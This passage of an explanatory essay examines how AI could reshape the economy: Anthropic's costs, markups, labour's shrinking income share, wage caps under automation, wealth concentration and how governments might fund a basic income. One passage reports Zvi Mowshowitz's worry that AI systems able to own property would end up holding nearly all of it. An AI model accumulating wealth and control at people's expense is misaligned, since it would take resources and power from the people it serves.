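Despite this markup, Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, at $34.5 billion against $33.2 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and must pay for much of this whether or not it uses it. Its customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

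So far, buyers and the suppliers of computing have gained more from AI than AI companies' profits would suggest. Anthropic paid significantly more for computing bought at short notice than for computing it had reserved for years, as happens when capacity is scarce. Few companies supply computing. In recent years, Nvidia has designed most of the chips that run AI, TSMC has manufactured most of the advanced ones, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have rented out well over half of the world's cloud computing. If many AI companies compete for customers but depend on a few suppliers, the suppliers' owners can keep part of the gain.

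Investors expect AI companies to earn higher profits later. Before the share sale, MarketWatch reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which would make little sense if its profits stayed near zero. The *International AI Safety Report* describes one way profits might rise. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, and the market becomes more concentrated.

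### Markups across the economy

If technology has already made many industries cheaper to run, their markups might show whether owners kept the gains. The best-known estimate, from De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger's *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), is that the average American markup rose from 21 percent of marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. At those markups, a product with a marginal cost of $10 would have sold for $12.10 in 1980 and $16.10 in 2016. The median markup did not change, so the rise came from companies with already high markups and from customers moving to them.

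Companies don't publish their marginal costs, so economists have to infer them. De Loecker and colleagues used

price ÷ marginal cost = *θ* × sales ÷ cost of goods sold,

where *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1 percent more labour, materials and other inputs that it can easily adjust. A company with $150 of sales, $100 of costs and a *θ* of 0.9 has a ratio of 1.35, which is a markup of 35 percent. The answer depends on what accountants count as a cost and on which companies are in the data.

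Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on the article, found that its code had dropped 27 percent of the available observations, an omission not reported in the article. When they restored those observations, the average markup still ended up at a similar level, but nearly all of the increase came from finance and insurance. Without that industry, the average markup rose only from just under 30 percent in the mid-1980s to about 35 percent in 2016.

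The markup estimates for financial companies are hard to believe. The mortgage company Fannie Mae had an estimated markup of 2,130 percent in 2016, because the data included the interest it received in sales but typically left out the interest it paid. De Loecker and colleagues replied that outliers in the pharmaceutical industry caused the different results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole industry and got much the same answer, so the reply is unconvincing.

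The dispute is wider than one data set. Baker and Scott Morton still think market power has grown, because studies with very different methods and weaknesses point the same way. Both sides of the dispute over the data set agree that sales have moved towards companies with high markups, which is important for AI. Benkard and colleagues suggest that this may reflect technologies that need more capital, or a shift to less competitive markets.

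Even a 61 percent markup would not prevent abundance if it stayed at 61 percent as costs fell. If a product's marginal cost fell from $10 to $1, its price would fall from $16.10 to $1.61. Removing the markup entirely would lower prices by 38 percent, much less than the tenfold falls in cost that optimists expect. The danger is that a price stays the same while the cost falls, as could happen with sofosbuvir, which sold for more than 600 times what it cost to make.

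### When buyers gain and when owners do

| Market condition | Gains go mainly to buyers | Gains go mainly to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Rivals can copy it or rent it | A patent, copyright or secret keeps it exclusive |
| Fixed cost | Small compared with the market, or paid by somebody else | So large that only a few companies can enter |
| Inputs | Many suppliers, who can expand | A few suppliers, who can't expand or choose not to |
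| Switching | Customers can leave easily | Customers lose their contacts, data or adaptations |
| Bargaining | A large buyer can refuse the price | Individuals need the product and have no alternative |

Prices for bread, clothing and furniture would probably follow costs down if many companies could buy or rent capable robots. No one has exclusive rights to make bread, for example, opening a bakery costs little compared with the size of the market, and customers can easily switch shops. But if one company had the only robots good enough to do the work, it could raise the rental price until bakers were little better off than when they employed people, and bread would not get much cheaper.

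Lower prices are less certain for new medicines and the most capable AI, because their owners have to recover large investments. AI currently has enough competitors to keep prices falling, but a new drug usually has no competitors at first. A rival may still develop another treatment for the same disease.

Some of the profit that owners keep would reach ordinary people through pension funds and other shareholdings, and governments could tax part of it. A household with no assets would gain little unless the government gave it some of the tax revenue.

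Governments also influence the size of that profit by deciding how long patents last, when to permit generic copies, which companies may merge, and whether a dominant company must let rivals connect to its network. They could pay for research and let anyone make the result, which would lower prices but leave taxpayers with the fixed cost. A ban on publishing model weights would remove some of the cheapest competitors to closed models, whatever its benefits for safety.

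Rules such as patent terms are political choices, even though they don't involve giving anyone money. In Europe, Gilead's revenue from sofosbuvir did not affect how long the drug was protected. Within three years of launch, global sales had passed the $11 billion Gilead paid for the company that developed it, but the European patent lasts until 2028, and some countries have granted extensions into 2029.

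## What people would live on if wages fell away

Most households get their money from wages. If machines took over the work, people would have to live on income from property or on transfers, unless some kinds of paid work survived.

### Workers' share of income today

American workers' pay and benefits have already fallen to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, as of the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Most of the rest is the capital share, which goes to owners of assets, though some is taxes or the earnings of self-employed people.

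Labor's share has also fallen by another official measure, which covers nonfarm businesses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level* reports a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

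Most of this fall in labour's share came before today's AI existed. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI, as Roytburg reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the fall comes from weaker bargaining power, automation of every kind, or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). For instance, if a dentist takes the same money as profit instead of salary, labour's measured share can fall although nobody's work or income has changed. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel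 in June 2026 that one recalculation with consistent accounting found no long-term fall at all.

Imas had also seen hardly any effect of AI on American employment, apart from slightly weaker hiring of junior programmers. The share of people of prime working age who had jobs was close to the peak it reached in 2000.

The past decline in labour's share of business income is a poor guide to full automation. The share fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 1960 and 2026, and at that pace it would take another 250 years to reach zero. If machines replaced most workers within a few decades, the share would have to fall far faster than it ever has.

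### When machines raise wages and when they replace them

Whether more machines make workers richer or poorer depends largely on whether workers are needed to run them. Suppose a town has ten drivers, and each van on the road brings in $300 a day. Drivers will work for as little as $50 a day, and owners will send out a van for as little as $50 a day. Self-driving equipment, once invented, costs $60 a day per van.

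| Vans in the town | What sets a driver's daily pay | Daily takings | Drivers' total pay | Drivers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that need drivers | Drivers compete for vans: $50 | $2,400 | $400 | 17% |
| 12 that need drivers | Owners compete for drivers: $250 | $3,000 | $2,500 | 83% |
| 12 that can drive themselves | Cost of the equipment: $60 | $3,600 | $600 | 17% |
| 120 that can drive themselves | Cost of the equipment: $60 | $36,000 | $600 | 2% |

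While vans need drivers, buying four more vans cuts the owners' income from $2,000 to $500, because the owners bid against each other for drivers. Economists call machines and workers gross complements when the owners' share of income falls as they add machines. Once vans can drive themselves, the two are gross substitutes, and the owners' share rises with every van they add. Real economies are less extreme than this town. The last row also assumes that customers want ten times as many deliveries at the same price.

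### A wage of 2.8 cents an hour

Some economists doubt that wages would disappear even if machines were better than people at everything. They point to comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains if each worker does the job in which they give up the least.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can wash 100 windows or cook 20 meals, and a person can wash two windows or cook one meal. Each meal the robot cooks leaves five windows unwashed, while each meal the person cooks leaves only two. So the owner can gain by keeping the robot on windows and buying meals from the person.

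The principle guarantees that there is a trade worth making, but not that the person can live on what it pays. In the earlier example, an hour of robot time cost 56 cents once robots built robots. A robot could then cook a meal for 2.8 cents, excluding ingredients, and nobody would pay a person more than that to spend an hour cooking the same meal. Working 2,000 hours would bring in $56 a year, and the household in the earlier example needs $6,000 for land rent alone.

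But those 2.8 cents would still buy a meal, which is all the person could have cooked in that hour. The wage would buy as many meals as before, but far less of the things that robots cannot make more cheaply, such as land.

### Restrepo's cap on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turned this reasoning into a model of the whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that computers can eventually do any job if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. People still earn wages, because hiring them frees computers for other work. But nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that could replace them:

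highest possible wage = price of a unit of computing × units needed to do the worker's most demanding task.

If replacing an hour of a nurse's hardest work takes 500 units of computing at 10 cents each, the nurse can earn up to $50 an hour. That limit stays at $50 even if the economy becomes a thousand times larger. Since total income grows with the number of computers but wages do not, labour's share of it falls towards zero.

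Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and feeding people are examples. In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, might still be done only by people, but only because they would do it for less than the cost of automating it.

It is hard to say how soon this cap would matter. Restrepo estimates the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. The cap could matter before then, because computers often need far less capacity than a brain to do the same task, as when pocket calculators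 replaced people paid to do arithmetic.

Restrepo also shows that total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Workers who moved to a zone without AI could produce exactly what they did before AGI. If their work in the AI economy were worth less than that, moving them would raise total output. In an efficient economy, moving workers can't raise total output, so their work in the AI economy must be worth at least as much as what they produced before.

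This is reassuring about workers as a group, but some could still lose a great deal. The argument also fails if production needs another scarce input, because people in the AI-free zone would have to outbid the owners of machines for land and energy. Restrepo expects AI to make both more plentiful. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and land rents combined would not fall, and that people own land just as they own their labour. But many people own no land, so they could lose wages while landowners collected higher rents.

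Pay might not fall smoothly. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computers are plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, a breakthrough can wipe out the extra pay for a skill all at once. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) used an earlier model and found that wages could collapse and later grow ever faster once AI automated research. That calculation left out fixed resources such as land, which Korinek and Suh thought would probably limit growth eventually.

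### Work that machines leave to people

Wages could do much better if there were some essential job that machines could never do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that labour would then keep a fixed share of income, however much computing power the economy has. If physical work accounts for 30 percent of the value of production, workers keep getting 30 percent of income. The proof uses a standard formula in which people always spend the same fraction of their money on physical work. It also assumes that some task can never be automated, which Restrepo denies.

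Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management (not the Charles Jones who wrote about weak links), expects automation to keep creating bottlenecks that only people can clear. According to Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the one outcome he dreads is mediocre AI. It might be worse than brilliant AI because it could replace workers without saving enough to compensate them. If a system that costs $95,000 a year replaces a programmer who earns $100,000, the employer saves only $5,000. If the system costs $1,000, the employer saves $99,000.

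Philip Trammell, whom Patel interviewed together with Imas, thinks AI is unlikely to stay in that awkward range, because machines able to take so many jobs would also make the economy grow quickly. Imas worries that pay might fall so gradually that governments never see an emergency and don't respond. Telephone companies replaced their operators with machines between about 1920 and 1940, and most of the operators found other work for less money.

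Some customers may also want a person to serve them even if a machine could do the job. Imas calls such jobs the relational sector. He includes jobs in which only one task has to be done by a human, such as that of a doctor who explains a diagnosis after machines have done everything else. In an experiment he described, people would pay much more for a unique art print by a human artist than for one by AI. They would pay much less for the human print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies did not change what they would pay for the AI print. So people seem to value a connection with the artist, and to value it less when the artist sells to many customers.

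Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in 1400 who tried to predict what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. The economist might have expected people to buy all the yurts, yoghurt and horses they wanted and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects much the same to happen again, though he considers either outcome possible.

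Someone would also have to pay for all this human service. People without machines could cut one another's hair, but each time they paid a robot owner or a landlord, they would have less money to spend on each other, and only spending by owners could replace it. If one household in 100 owned the machines, it would have to buy enough service to support the other 99.

### Why Piketty may be right about the future

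If output keeps growing but wages don't, income will depend mainly on who owns the machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, approaches this issue through the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty. In a 2013 book, Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more and get higher returns, until a war, heavy taxes or a reckless heir interrupts the process.

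Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. In the town with 12 vans and ten drivers, owners who bought more vans lowered their own income and raised wages, and Trammell and Patel believe whole economies have worked the same way. The share of income going to owners of capital in rich countries stayed between 20 and 40 percent for a very long time. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that machines have not easily replaced workers, at least in the United States. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady, when it should have accelerated if machines had been able to multiply without workers.

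Piketty had some evidence that machines and workers are not complements. If they were, capital owners' share of income in Britain and France should have risen in the middle of the twentieth century, when both countries had relatively little capital, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that one anomaly shouldn't outweigh all the other evidence.

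Full automation would remove a limit on wealth inequality. In the past, heavy saving would have pushed returns down and wages up, but returns could stay high if machines needed no workers. Suppose two families each own $1 million and earn 10 percent a year. If one reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests half, their fortunes grow by 9 and 5 percent a year. The first family is more than six times as rich as the second after 50 years, and 42 times as rich after 100.

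Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to keep getting higher returns, because ordinary savers have little access to young private companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell sounded less worried by June 2026, when he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon. Anthropic did so in November.

Young people would be in a particularly weak position. Today they can start with nothing, earn a wage and save part of it. Without wages, they could begin to save only if somebody gave them money or assets, and a person who spent an inheritance might never be able to replace it.

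### Who owns what now

The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's assets earned the same rate of return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

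About 25 percent of Americans have zero or negative net worth, and 42 percent own no stocks. The last column below applies Trammell and Patel's 2023 figures to a hypothetical year in which stocks pay an average of $10,000 per household.

| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stocks | Average stock income per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $540,000 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $43,000 |
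| Next 40% | 6% | $1,500 |
| Poorest half | 1% | $200 |

The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect houses to gain much less value from automation than companies do, because houses aren't used to make robots, chips or energy. A typical American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the price is for the building and for being near other people. Robots could construct a better building for less money, and people without jobs would have less reason to live near a city.

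Song's model, in which cheaper goods can push rents up, seems to imply the opposite. Both conclusions could be right about different places, since the very rich may bid up prices on the best beaches but not in the suburbs of Kansas City. Owning a house also saves people from paying rent, even if nobody wants to buy it.

### Unequal but not poor

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. Albrecht points out that investors buy another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI equipment goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30 percent of its value a year and investors want 3 percent on top, each new machine has to return 33 percent, however many machines there already are. Investors stop adding machines once returns fall below that, which might happen when capital's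 share reaches 60 to 80 percent.

Trammell has conceded part of this. He told Patel that one robot might turn into 100 within a year while the price of robots fell just as fast, so rapid multiplication need not mean high returns. If Albrecht is right, workers could do well even if their share of income halved, because 30 percent of an economy ten times as large is five times 60 percent of today's. Whether most people would benefit depends on how many still had jobs. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that wages might be very high even under full automation. Their main concern is inequality, which could be severe even in a society with no poor people.

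In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees little wrong with such an unequal society. He would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, plus freedom from ageing, while other people owned galaxies. But he thinks people with neither capital nor useful labour will starve, however far prices fall, unless somebody supports them. He thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone in great comfort.

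The stock figures support both of his points. If automation raised the average household's income from stocks to $1 million a year, households in the poorest half would get an average of $20,000, more than twice what the earlier household needs after a 90 percent fall in prices. But many households in that half own no stocks and would get nothing.

Mowshowitz's larger doubt is whether people would keep owning the machines. If AI systems could own property and invested it better than people, he expects the AI systems would end up with nearly all of it. Plans that relied on people's shareholdings would then fail, as would plans that relied on wages.

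The technology analyst Ben Thompson is less worried. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he reasons that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and he asks why it would then matter who owns the robots. Ownership would still matter because the owners of robots that could feed everyone would have to agree to use them that way. Thompson does expect ideas about property to change amid such plenty. He also expects new jobs to appear, as they did when farming's share of American employment fell from 81 percent in 1810 to 1 percent two centuries later. But farm machinery left people plenty of other work that machines couldn't do, while full automation would leave only work for which customers preferred a human. Thompson is confident that there would be a lot of that work.

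### Automation without workers' savings

Workers also help pay for automation, because banks and pension funds invest their savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, worked out when automation could continue without that money.

Suppose an economy earns $100 a year, with $60 going to workers and $40 to the owners of machines and AI. Workers save 5 percent of their income and owners save 30 percent. Maintaining the machines and automating further costs $14 a year. The owners save only $12, so they need $2 of the $3 that workers save. If automation then shifts $10 from wages to owners, the owners save $15 and can pay the full $14 themselves. Edhan and Hellman call this condition automation breakaway. It can happen even if automation shrinks the economy slightly. If total income fell to $98 and owners received $50 of it, they would still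 save $15.

Before breakaway, automation could run short of money if it destroyed wages too quickly. After breakaway, the loss of wages would no longer slow it down. This result is theoretical, and Edhan and Hellman don't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

They also explain how total wages could shrink without average pay falling among people with jobs. A job with ten essential tasks needs a person until machines can do all ten. If machines can do 95 percent of tasks, and jobs combine tasks at random, about 40 percent of such jobs still need a person. If machines can do 99 percent, fewer than 10 percent of the jobs do. Total wages could therefore shrink mainly because jobs vanished, while the people who still had jobs earned as much as before or more, even if most adults had none.

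### Countries without AI firms

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' supply of underused workers, who become much more productive when a country imports modern equipment and methods. A clothing company opens a factory in Bangladesh because people there will sew for low wages. If robots could sew equally cheaply anywhere, the company would no longer have that reason to go there, and poor countries could stop catching up. Incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with.

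Natural resources would help only some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income. Foreigners also own much of the resource wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The outlook is better if most of AI's value goes to its users, as happened with electricity. Imas thinks this could happen if free models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, since businesses in Nigeria could then use nearly the same AI as businesses in California. He points out that mobile banking is already much more common in Nigeria than in Germany. But if cheap AI also did people's jobs, it would help Nigerian companies more than Nigerian workers.

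Trammell therefore recommends that poor countries buy shares in the world's AI supply chain now, through a public wealth fund or by helping citizens to invest, while also training people to use AI. If returns became as high as some forecasts imply, even small investments could become valuable. At 30 percent a year, $500 would grow to about $95,000 in 20 years. Nobody can count on such a return, and the people who would need it most do not have $500 to invest. Investing $500 for each of the 2.69 billion people who cannot afford a healthy diet would cost about $1.3 trillion. Many of their governments could not pay for it, and rich countries' welfare systems mostly support their own residents.

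## What public provision would cost a government

Even if houses and food became very cheap, a government that provided them to everyone would have fewer robots and less tax revenue left for data centres, defence, research or interest on the national debt. In the earlier example, an hour of robot time cost 56 cents to produce. If armies and chip makers want more robots than exist, a housing ministry will have to outbid them, and the price of an hour will stay well above 56 cents until factories build enough robots to meet demand.

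### Twelve thousand dollars for each adult

The United States had about 270 million adults in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years* (2026). Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, a tenth of the country's output. The budget figures below are for the year to September 2026 and are estimates from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). The official totals, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), were almost identical.

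| | Amount | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Federal revenue | $5.4 trillion | 16.7% |
| Federal spending | $7.4 trillion | 22.9% |
| of which interest | $1.1 trillion | 3.4% |
| Deficit | $2.0 trillion | 6.2% |
| $12,000 for each adult | $3.2 trillion | 10.0% |

To pay for this out of taxes, the government would have to raise 60 percent more revenue than it does now. To stop borrowing as well, it would need nearly twice its current revenue. If it borrowed the money instead at 4.8 percent, the rate ten-year government bonds reached in 2026, each year of payments would add another $155 billion to annual interest costs until the government repaid the debt. Cutting other programmes would save some money, but many pensioners already get more than $1,000 a month from Social Security and would lose out if the new payment replaced it.

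Taxpayers would give up less than the $3.24 trillion, because they would also receive the payment. For example, five people who together earn $300,000 could pay a 20 percent tax to fund a $12,000 payment to each of them.

| Income | Tax | Payment | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
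| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $180,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | −$24,000 |

The government collects $60,000, but only $24,000 of it moves from one person to another. The smaller figure is a fair defence of a universal basic income in today's economy, but that defence weakens as wages disappear. If one owner received the whole $300,000 and the other four people had nothing, the owner would lose $48,000, twice as much, to fund the same payments.

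Falling prices would greatly reduce the cost of public provision. After a 90 percent fall in the price of reproducible goods, the household in the earlier example would need $8,400 a year, or $4,200 per adult if it has two. Paying $4,200 a year to every American adult would cost $1.13 trillion, about a fifth of current federal revenue.

### A payment that keeps up with average income

The small-share argument assumes that the minimum stays fixed while the economy grows. The table compares a fixed payment with one that rises in line with average income, assuming constant prices and population.

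| Annual output | Cost of a fixed $12,000 | Left for everything else | Payment that rises with income | Its cost | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 trillion | $3.2 trillion (10%) | $29 trillion | $12,000 | $3.2 trillion (10%) | $29 trillion |
| $65 trillion | $3.2 trillion (5%) | $61 trillion | $24,000 | $6.5 trillion (10%) | $58 trillion |
| $129 trillion | $3.2 trillion (2.5%) | $126 trillion | $48,000 | $12.9 trillion (10%) | $116 trillion |

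A payment that rises in proportion to income always takes the same share of output, so it gets no harder to afford as the economy grows. When output doubles, the amount left for everyone else doubles too. As a compromise, the payment could rise more slowly than output. If it rose by 41 percent with each doubling of output, then after five doublings every adult would get about $68,000 a year and the programme would take 1.8 percent of output.

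### Why the minimum tends to rise

American politicians have mostly let public spending grow with the economy. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, found that benefit spending, excluding Social Security and the main health programmes, showed no trend as a share of output over the past six decades. Defence spending has kept its share for three decades. If benefits had only kept their purchasing power, they would have shrunk a lot as a share of output over the six decades, unless many more people had claimed them. But total spending can keep pace with output through new programmes and extra claimants, without each person getting more.

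Only some poverty lines rise with incomes. The American government adjusts its official line only for prices, so an income at that line buys roughly what it did in the 1960s. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if they have less than 60 percent of their country's median income, so that threshold rises with typical incomes.

Social Security uses both methods. A worker's starting pension reflects wage growth up to retirement, and after that the pension rises only with prices. Suppose someone retires in 2026 on $24,000 a year. If wages grow 2 percent a year faster than prices, a person with a similar career who retires in 2046 will get about $35,700 in today's money, while the first pensioner still gets $24,000. If wages grow 10 percent a year faster than prices, the later pension will be about $161,000. The present rules would produce that gap, but voters seem unlikely to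 accept it for long.

Part of the pressure comes from what Keynes called relative needs, but a richer society can also make new things necessary. Once banks and doctors deal with everyone online, a person without a phone has trouble getting money or medicine, which wasn't true when nobody had a phone.

The same pressure makes it less likely that AI will repair public finances, as officials hope. On current projections, federal debt will reach 175 percent of annual output in 2056. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if AI raised annual productivity growth by an extra half a percentage point, the figure would be 39 points lower. About 30 of those points come from benefits and public services growing more slowly than the economy. If politicians let them grow as fast as the economy, as they usually have, most of the improvement disappears. The economy in this scenario is also only 16 percent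 larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, far short of a doubling.

### When wages no longer pay for government

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. Some of that money is tax on dividends and other investment income. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts the share that comes from labour at about three quarters.

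Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, according to Ieong, Saputra and colleagues in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. The next table uses invented rates, 25 percent on wages and 12 percent on capital income, to show what would happen to such a government.

| Workers' share of income | Revenue per $100 of income | Tax on capital income that would restore $19.80 |
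|---|---|---|
| 60% | $19.80 | 12% |
| 30% | $15.90 | 17.6% |
| 10% | $13.30 | 19.2% |
| 0% | $12.00 | 19.8% |

Revenue falls as a share of income but can still grow in dollars. If total income doubled while workers' share fell from 60 to 30 percent, revenue would rise from $19.80 to $31.80. Even with no wages, a tax of about 30 percent on capital income would pay for everything this government did before, plus a basic income worth a tenth of the economy. That is well within the range that workers pay now, so the rate itself is not the obstacle, though owners' ability to avoid or block the tax might be.

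Near-term estimates show the same lag on a smaller scale. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of Yale's Budget Lab, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. That gain would roughly double if workers kept their 2026 share of income. Iselin told Axios, in *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), that without substantial changes to capital taxes the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table". The $216 billion would cover only about 7 percent of the $12,000 payments.

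*How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a summary article by Dynan and her colleagues, compares two scenarios. In one, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and all the gains go to the richest fifth of people, partly as wages. In the other, it adds a full point but all the gains go to owners of capital. Debt ends up 49 points lower in both, because the tax rate on capital income is more than 40 percent below the rate on income generally, which cancels the budget benefit of the second scenario's faster growth.

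ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base is safe, because displaced workers will find other jobs and only a dramatic and lasting fall in labour's share would erode it. If that is right, governments will also have far fewer people to support, so a lasting loss of revenue and a large rise in the need for support would occur together or not at all. A government could still have a few bad years while workers find new jobs. Price and Suresh estimate that the shock to public finances would be like a recession even if displaced workers eventually found similar pay.

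Raising the tax on wages can't solve this. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that any wage tax could raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = *L* ÷ (1 + *ε* × *L*).

Here *L* is workers' share of output, and *ε* is the percentage by which people cut their work when tax lowers their take-home share by 1 percent. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers get 60 percent of output, a wage tax could raise at most 46 percent of output. If they get 10 percent, it could raise at most 9.5 percent, which is less than the $12,000 payments would cost. Raising even that much would mean taking 95 percent of every wage. Once workers' share fell below about 18 percent, no wage tax could raise as much as the federal government collects today.

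### Taxing what owners spend or what they own

Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving first to taxes on consumption. People who live off shares pay these taxes when they spend, and the taxes don't discourage saving the way a tax on investment income does. Suppose a shareholder has $100 and can earn 10 percent by waiting a year to spend it. With a 50 percent sales tax, the money buys $66.67 worth of goods now or $73.33 worth next year, so waiting still buys 10 percent more. With a 50 percent tax on investment income, waiting buys only 5 percent more.

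They calculate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all the taxes that American governments collect, which come to a quarter of output. Adding a basic income worth a tenth of output would raise the rate to about 52.5 percent. Recipients would pay this tax too, so $12,000 would buy only about $7,900 worth of goods before tax, and the government would have to give them about $18,300 for them to buy the full $12,000 worth. Recipients would still gain overall, because richer people spend more and so pay more of the tax.

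A consumption tax does not reach income that owners reinvest. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a late stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, put nearly all the economy's output into more machines. People could then get a share only if governments taxed capital.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare ways of paying for a basic income. They point out that an equal payment by itself doesn't change the dollar gap between rich and poor, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. If one person has an income of $10,000 and another has $100,000, they are still $90,000 apart after each gets another $12,000. But the richer person now has about five times as much as the poorer one, down from ten times, and the poorer person's income has more than doubled, which matters more for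 material abundance.

They favour taxing physical capital, including chips and robots. A tax on AI's output, such as a charge per token, would work for a while, but they expect it to raise less and less relative to the economy. Companies can copy AI software onto as much hardware as they have, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners collect most of the income. The model behind this recommendation leaves out land and energy, and if those became scarcer than robots, the best thing to tax would change.

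Growiec and colleagues also warn that a basic income fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. This is a fair worry about inequality, but a household that can buy everything it needs with $12,000 is no worse off when other people's incomes double. They suggest tying the payment to capital income, and admit that owners would then have a reason to lobby for slower increases. Universal basic capital avoids a yearly argument over increases because dividends grow with profits. Growiec and colleagues would stop people from selling their stakes or accumulating more, since otherwise ownership would become concentrated again.

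### A debt fixed in dollars

If AI made most things cheaper, a government would need fewer dollars for medicines, buildings and cash payments, but it would still owe its lenders the same number of dollars. American public debt is about $32.3 trillion, equal to a year's output. If prices halved and the country produced the same goods as before, a year's output would be worth about $16 trillion, and the debt would equal two years of it. If prices fell by 90 percent while production rose tenfold, a year's output would still be worth about $32 trillion, and the debt would still equal one year of it.

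Price and Suresh warn that if companies sell AI at cost, prices and profits would fall, and tax revenue could shrink even though people had as many goods as before. If monopolists owned the AI, most of the lost wages would become profits that the government could tax, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. A government may therefore find it easiest to raise money when buyers have gained least from falling costs.

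A central bank can resist a general fall in prices by creating money, and Musk's proposal to pay people with new money would do the same. There has been no such fall so far. American consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

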